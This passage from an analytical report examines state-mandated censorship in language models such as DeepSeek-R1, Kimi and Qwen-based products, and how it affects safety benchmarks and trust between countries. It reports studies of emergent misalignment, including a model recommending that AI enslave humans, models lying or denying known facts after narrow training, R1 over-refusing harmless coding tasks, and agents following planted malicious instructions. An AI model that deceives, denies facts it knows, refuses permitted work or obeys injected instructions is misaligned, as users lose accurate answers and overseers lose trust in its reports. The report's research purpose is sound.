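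- **Emergent misalignment.** This is the name for broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which then affected its code. It offers this only as a possibility.
- **Ordinary training text.** R1 may have picked up hostile associations from the web before DeepSeek did any political training.
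- **Partial refusal.** R1 refused 45 percent of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning. Some of the bad code could come from cases where it nearly refused.
- **Any added context.** Mentioning an industry or a place might make code worse whatever the politics.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, provide some evidence against the last explanation. They added neutral details about industries such as nuclear power and healthcare to programming requests for several models. Automated tools flagged 14.0 percent of programs without these details and 11.4 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). But they did not test political terms, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote code for only 43 percent of their prompts.

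Researchers could further narrow the list of possible causes by running CrowdStrike's tasks on a version of R1 that an independent group has retrained to discuss Chinese politics. If the flaws disappeared, the political training would be a likely cause. Researchers could also look at how Western models respond to one of CrowdStrike's wordings, "run by the Islamic State". If those models wrote worse code in response, that would suggest that hostile associations can affect code without any Chinese political training.

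The refusals are stronger evidence than the flaws. Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong, but R1 refused nearly half the time, even though the tasks were harmless. Its over-refusal extends beyond political speech to programming.

### Does learning to conceal one thing change the rest?

The idea of emergent misalignment comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) recounts that the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of unrelated questions, up from none before the training. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans.

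Narrow training can also reduce honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on flawed code, mathematics or medical advice, then tested whether it would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. On questions about facts, its honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 with the flawed mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 with the flawed medical advice. But the flawed mathematics raised the honesty score on the disinformation part of the test. On a separate test of deception, the model trained on the most insecure code did about as well as the original Llama.

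Larger models can change too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

Asking a model about itself may not reveal such a change. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model in six kinds of bad behaviour. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned.

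This evidence applies to mandates only by analogy. A model trained on bad medical advice learns to harm users for no apparent reason, whereas one trained to say "I can't discuss this subject" learns to follow a restriction and is telling the truth. I expect open refusals to do little damage to a model's honesty elsewhere. Training a model to deny facts it knows is much closer to these experiments, so mandates that reward official answers over refusals are probably riskier.

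Direct evidence is scarce. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, found that models trained to conceal a topic wrote less fluent and more repetitive stories on unrelated subjects than models told to conceal it. This loss of quality doesn't show that the models became less honest. Agarwal's recipe experiment found that a trained restriction changed what a model said professional chefs would do, but that change was still within the subject of cooking. Gao and colleagues trained VC-LLM on official positions and could have checked its behaviour on other subjects, but they left the protection of its general abilities and wider safety to future work.

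There is also some evidence against a large effect. Chinese models don't score consistently lower than American ones on general honesty tests, and they probably would if political training had badly damaged their honesty. This comparison is crude because the models differ in many other ways and developers may repair some of the damage with later training.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a trained denial may be only a reflex. A reflex about Tellmar would be unlikely to affect answers about tax or medicine.

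Good behaviour can also spread. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more honest in quite different situations, though it calls the effect of training data on honesty elsewhere "mostly an open question". A rule requiring models to disclose their restrictions might therefore make them more honest on other subjects, but no known study has tested this.

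The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could train one copy of a model to openly refuse questions about Tellmar, another to deny the shooting, and a third to answer accurately, then compare their honesty on unrelated subjects. If only the copy trained to deny the shooting became less honest, the problem would be false denials rather than restrictions in general.

### When censorship looks like safety

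Many safety tests credit a model for refusing a request, whether it refused because the request was harmful or because the request mentioned a forbidden subject.

In InfoOps Bench (July 2026), Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts based on claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed campaigns. They measured each model's "integrity", the share of its responses that neither repeated the harmful claim nor made it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3 percent for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

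The scores alone don't show why a model declined, so the table also gives results for the controls Quelle and colleagues used, which were uncontroversial facts and well-supported criticism of China. Each figure is the share of responses that kept the claim intact.

| Model | State campaigns | Uncontroversial facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
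| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |

Kimi K3 refused to repeat accurate criticism of China as often as it refused to spread propaganda, although the first column alone makes it look like one of the safer models. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with two thirds of the state campaigns but fewer than a fifth of the accurate criticisms, roughly the reverse of what a safety test should reward.

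Quelle and colleagues conclude that political censorship accounts for part of these two companies' refusals to help with influence operations. The controls make this plausible but don't measure the size of that part. The campaign claims come from states that are mostly friendly to China, so a filter against criticism of China would catch them only when they mention a sensitive subject. Kimi also questioned the truth of 74 percent of the campaign claims, compared with 28 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so much of its caution is probably genuine. A breakdown by subject would help, because censorship should raise refusals mainly on claims that mention subjects such as Taiwan or Xinjiang.

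Claude Haiku's score is misleading for a different reason. The model kept the claim intact for only 70 percent of the uncontroversial facts, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the grader treated as weakening the claim. Some of its high integrity score therefore reflects general caution about political posts. A government that bought models on the integrity score alone would rank Kimi above GPT-5.6 Sol. It would need the controls to see that Kimi is much less willing to write about the Tiananmen massacre.

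## What do mandates mean for trust between countries?

A state value mandate can affect people abroad who use that country's chatbots, or local products built on its models. Countries can rely on each other's models without sharing values, but buyers need to know what a model withholds and who can change that. Governments have begun to test foreign models, mostly separately, and developers still give buyers little of this information.

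### How a rule crosses a border

Liu and colleagues point out that older censorship systems were tied to a jurisdiction, because a regulator could compel only domestic companies. A language model can carry its restrictions abroad through a hosted service or open weights.

Chinese models are harder to trace when they spread through their weights, because a company can download a model, train it further and sell the result under its own name. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Colville and colleagues. Many Chinese licences don't require developers to name the model they started from, so customers may never learn which one it was.

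| How the user gets the model | Who receives the questions | Restrictions that come with it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer | Those in the weights, system prompt and filters |
| Weights on the user's own machine | Nobody else | Those in the weights |
| Another company's product built on the weights | That company | Whatever its retraining left in place, plus any it adds |
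| A new model trained on the first model's answers | Whoever runs the new model | Those in the copied answers, plus any in the new model's own starting weights |

### What DeepSeek-R1 carries in its weights

Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global censorship", such as when nearly all models refuse to explain how to make explosives, from "local censorship", which is found only in one developer's model. To study local censorship in R1, they took subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They kept the 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly.

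For 97.3 percent of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. It openly declined to answer only 2.7 percent, so foreign users rarely see a notice that anything is missing.

Because the researchers chose these prompts because R1 failed on them, the collection can't show how often R1 fails. To measure that better, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects and kept them all. R1 restricted its answers to all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, where R1 restricted two thirds of its answers.

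The restrictions weakened in some languages. When the researchers translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 restricted 99.6 percent of its answers in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The rate in English was 100 percent only because of how the researchers chose the prompts.

DeepSeek's own models also differed. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, restricted only 13 percent of its answers to the same prompts. The comparison favours V3 because R1's failures determined which prompts were used, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A buyer can't assume that two models from one company have the same restrictions.

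DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, a process called distillation. They restricted at most 0.3 percent of their answers, but those answers were all in English, and the result may not hold in Chinese. When Frank tested a small DeepSeek-R1 model in Chinese, it mostly gave official propaganda.

Adding a restriction takes little training. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 restricted answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples for a Qwen model. The model then gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also gave them to some questions on other Chinese subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. A customer who checked only those scores would not notice the restriction.

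### Local products with foreign restrictions

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign firms that build on Chinese models, and found official Chinese positions or slanted answers in all ten. They asked each question three times and analysed the answers qualitatively, so the study is better evidence that such answers occur than of how often they occur. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence, funded the study.

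NurAI, the Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek, offers guidance to Muslim users. Its maker, Zetrix, also runs electronic services for the Malaysian government and got technical help from DeepSeek's staff. NurAI listed only positives when asked in Malay or Indonesian about China's international reputation. It declined to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, citing "security implications", although Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs. It also told users who asked about gay rights to repent. That answer presumably came from Zetrix, but users can't easily tell which company chose which answer.

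The Japanese company Abeja builds on Qwen2.5 and has received 100 million yen (about $650,000) in government grants to develop models. In one answer about Xinjiang, its model described itself as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". When a question used only the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japan's occupation of them, but when the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the model claimed that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times.

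Some products seem to protect their own governments too. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it about Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen, it gave the facts in English but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. They see this as local information control, but how Qwen generally handles human rights could also have contributed. Asking the original Qwen the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

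There is also evidence that restrictions don't always carry over to a new model trained on a restricted model's answers. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not. DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's was that the evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

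This result covers one pair of models and comes from a company that sells distilled models, though not ones made from Chinese models. CTGT also designed the new model for finance, so the answers it learned from may have contained little politics. The result is consistent with the English results for DeepSeek's own distilled models, but neither applies to a product like NurAI, which starts from a Chinese model's own weights.

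Developers can retrain those weights. The American company Perplexity did this to R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored subjects, and the resulting model did not restrict its answers to any of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts. It could still be wrong, as when it described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which GPT-4.1 flagged as false. Colville and colleagues found some Chinese influence in every retrained model they tested, but they also looked for subtle slant, which a count of refusals and stock statements can miss.

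### What government testers found

The most prominent government tests come from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. On average, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but it counts agreement with official claims, not refusals.

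The English figure and Colville and colleagues' study can both be right, although the study found that the downloadable version of the same model gave propaganda-style answers on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religion. CAISI averaged over a large set of questions, while Colville and colleagues picked a few subjects on which they expected problems.

CAISI is not neutral. Its announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The political findings are broadly consistent with independent research, but the Indonesian or Brazilian government, for example, would have good reason to want somebody else to repeat the tests.

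CAISI's later work is also less informative about political answers. CAISI (2026) assessed the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers abilities, security and safeguards, but neither included a political test. The published results don't support the assertion in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI has found ideological alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as aligned as the older R1-0528 in Chinese and less so in English, and the two newer models weren't tested for political alignment.

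The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* (2026) describes DeepSeek's answers about Estonia. The answers were fairly neutral on the restoration of independence in 1991 but more evasive about recent events. In 2023, China's ambassador to France said that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. DeepSeek mostly declined to discuss this remark, which concerns Estonia's existence as a state. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, it described good bilateral relations and mentioned no criticism.

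These omissions would matter to an Estonian user, and they resemble the answers about third countries that CEIAS later found. However, the chapter is thin as an audit. It doesn't give the model version, test dates or number of attempts, and it quotes DeepSeek's description of its own guidelines, which the model could have invented. The service concludes from the answers that Beijing aims to spread a distorted world view in the West. The answers are consistent with that aim, but also with a developer training one model to satisfy its domestic regulator and then releasing it everywhere.

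### Answers and data are separate problems

The Estonian chapter also warns that every question put to DeepSeek helps to train Chinese AI. That concern is about data and calls for a different remedy. If an Estonian ministry ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, it could avoid sending anything to China but still get an evasive answer about the ambassador. A foreign AI service could also answer every political question frankly and still keep a copy of the ministry's drafts.

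Most formal restrictions on DeepSeek in early 2025 were about data. Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems, and Taiwan barred public agencies from using them because of the risk of leaks. Italy's data protection authority stopped the company from processing Italians' personal data, and South Korea's authority suspended new downloads of the app until the company changed its privacy practices. A rule written to protect data may not cover a local product built on a DeepSeek model.

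Models also differ in how well they resist attackers. CAISI found that agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work as agents built on leading American models. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, did much better, and none of the 31 publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked it. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to this kind of weakness. Albergotti reports that nobody has produced solid evidence that Chinese models contain secret code to steal users' information.

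Just Security's article argues for testing Chinese models before restricting them. The US Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to stop American firms from hosting these models, as it banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 because the company was subject to Russian law. But a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded, and without published evidence it would look arbitrary to allies. The proposed tests cover security and ideological alignment together. Separate scores would be more useful, since a hospital might reject a model that attackers can hijack but might not care how it answers questions about Taiwan.

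### What exporters are selling

The United States also wants other countries to adopt its models. A White House order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of chips, data storage, models and applications. By July 2026 groups of companies had submitted 78 applications to take part, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The order aims to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, as quoted by CyberScoop. The programme therefore promotes American rules as well as products, but the federal demand for ideologically neutral models does not apply to foreign customers.

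Foreign customers also have to worry about losing access. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts that in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to US citizens. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 a day later. Customers may object to that model's politics, but nobody can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded.

American companies may also adapt their models to another state's speech rules. In February, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government. A member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family chairs OpenAI's partner on the project, G42. The new version would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's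 political line.

The public in the UAE would keep the global version, with restrictions where Emirati law requires them and a message telling users when one applies. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* promises to tell users in every affected answer what type of information was removed and why. It also rules out changes to the "substance or balance of facts".

Under these promises, OpenAI could openly withhold a fact but could not replace it with the government's account. That is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that follows the monarchy's line, unless the line affects only tone. An outsider could check the global version by asking it the question about prisons in Yemen from inside and outside the UAE, in Arabic and English. The government version would be harder to test because the public may not have access to it.

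Russia is also looking for foreign customers. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes an attempt to export the approach behind the new Russian law, which puts domestic models under state control. A buyer would need to ask whether the Russian values check was included. It should also ask where the model's weights came from, because several leading Russian models began as Chinese ones.

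### How Western models look from elsewhere

Many complaints about Western models concern language, price and control more than propaganda. Colville and colleagues quote Singapore's digital minister, who doubted that models trained mainly on English would serve Singapore and its neighbours well. The head of a Nigerian start-up that uses DeepSeek called models like it "flexible" and "low-cost", and said they contribute to local control of data. Zetrix advertises NurAI as an alternative to Western and Chinese models, which it says often neglect Islamic values and developing countries' priorities. The start-up and Zetrix are both selling products, but the demand they describe has also attracted public money.

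Chinese officials present the issue as one of power, accusing rich countries of withholding AI infrastructure from poorer ones. A June 2025 *People's Daily* article praised open source as a counter to "hegemonic" tactics. Chinese officials and scholars have also described AI as a way to break through a Western "information cocoon". This last argument gives foreign users a reason to be wary of Chinese models, because it implies that the models are a means of spreading a message.

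China's offers can come with political terms. According to Colville and colleagues, Chinese officials and African leaders started a plan in September 2024 to expand AI capacity in Africa in exchange for the African Union's adherence to China's vision of AI security. Both the US and China may thus tell African governments that the technology comes with a model of governance.

In the Oversight Board's tests, models, most of them American, refused requests to criticize restrictive governments far more often than requests to criticize freer ones. Thai or Cambodian users who distrust Western chatbots for this reason have evidence for that view.

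### Trust without shared values

Governments that disagree about Taiwan or religion could still agree on ways to check what a model withholds. Four measures would help, though each would miss something different.

| Measure | What it would verify | What it would miss | Who already does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published lists of restrictions | Whether a model withholds more than its developer admits | Restrictions too vague to list, and slant in permitted answers | Nobody in full; Russia plans to publish its test tasks |
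| Disclosed refusals | That a service has withheld something, and on what grounds | Unmarked omissions and substitutions | OpenAI has promised it for legal restrictions |
| Audits in several languages by several countries | Whether answers change with the language or the country discussed | Later versions, other access routes and subjects nobody asks about | CAISI tests several languages alone; the US and UK have tested several models jointly |
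| Open training data | Which accounts of an event the model could have learned | Undisclosed post-training | The Swiss developers of Apertus |

A public list of forbidden subjects is useful because outsiders can test it. If a developer lists Tiananmen and Xinjiang and its model also avoids questions about Estonia, the list is incomplete. Governments have an obvious reason to resist publishing such a list, because it would be embarrassing. CEIAS notes that Chinese developers' keyword lists are not public. A published text can also differ by language. The Chinese version of China's 2025 framework for AI safety includes a warning that illegal content threatens "ideological security", but Colville and colleagues found that the English version omits that phrase.

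Google has for years published counts of the removal requests it receives from governments, and model developers could do the same for restrictions. Developers could also name the model they started from. Colville and colleagues want the European Union to require this, because its AI Act obliges companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI but not which one. The Act also places lighter duties on a firm that only deploys a model than on one that substantially retrains it, which can discourage retraining that might remove a foreign restriction.

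Labels for Chinese models can be useful even without public evaluations, although Just Security's article calls them meaningless in that case. With a label on Abeja's product, a Japanese customer would have known to ask about the Senkaku Islands. But a label doesn't give the answer, and many buyers would not know what to ask.

Disclosed refusals would help those buyers most, because the notice appears when they need it. But the notice depends on the provider's software, and anyone who runs a copy of the weights can leave the notice out. Disclosed refusals would also do little about a model like R1, which rarely refuses openly.

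Joint audits would catch more. The British and American AI institutes have tested several models together. Their 2026 test of Kimi K3 covered its ability to attack computer systems, according to CAISI, the American institute. Ten governments share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has published key practices for evaluation, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Kenya and Singapore belong to the network, but China does not. CEPA counts three recent European assessments of Chinese models' political answers, none of them a joint project between governments.

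A political audit would need some agreement on facts, which even countries in a dispute can sometimes reach. Japanese and Chinese auditors can accept that both governments claim the Senkaku Islands, even though they won't agree on who owns them. They could then score whether an answer reports both claims. Each country could contribute questions about itself and the others, and graders could score the answers in each language without knowing which model wrote them. The auditors should test the weights and the hosted service separately, and repeat the work when the developer releases a new version. They should also publish their disagreements, so that a buyer in Nairobi can see, for example, that only the Chinese graders found an answer about Taiwan accurate.

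Just Security's article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for robust testing at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Poorer countries could contribute languages and questions to such an audit without building an institute of that size, though they would then depend on others for computing power.

Open training data would let researchers search for what a model could have learned about an event. Waight and colleagues could trace Chinese state media through CulturaX only because the collection is open. But a developer can publish trillions of words of real training data and still withhold the few examples that matter. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 examples to make a model restrict nearly every answer about Taiwan, so inspectors would need the post-training examples as well as the web text. They would also have to retrain the model to confirm that the published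 data produced it, which is feasible for a small model but far too expensive for most public bodies if the model is large.
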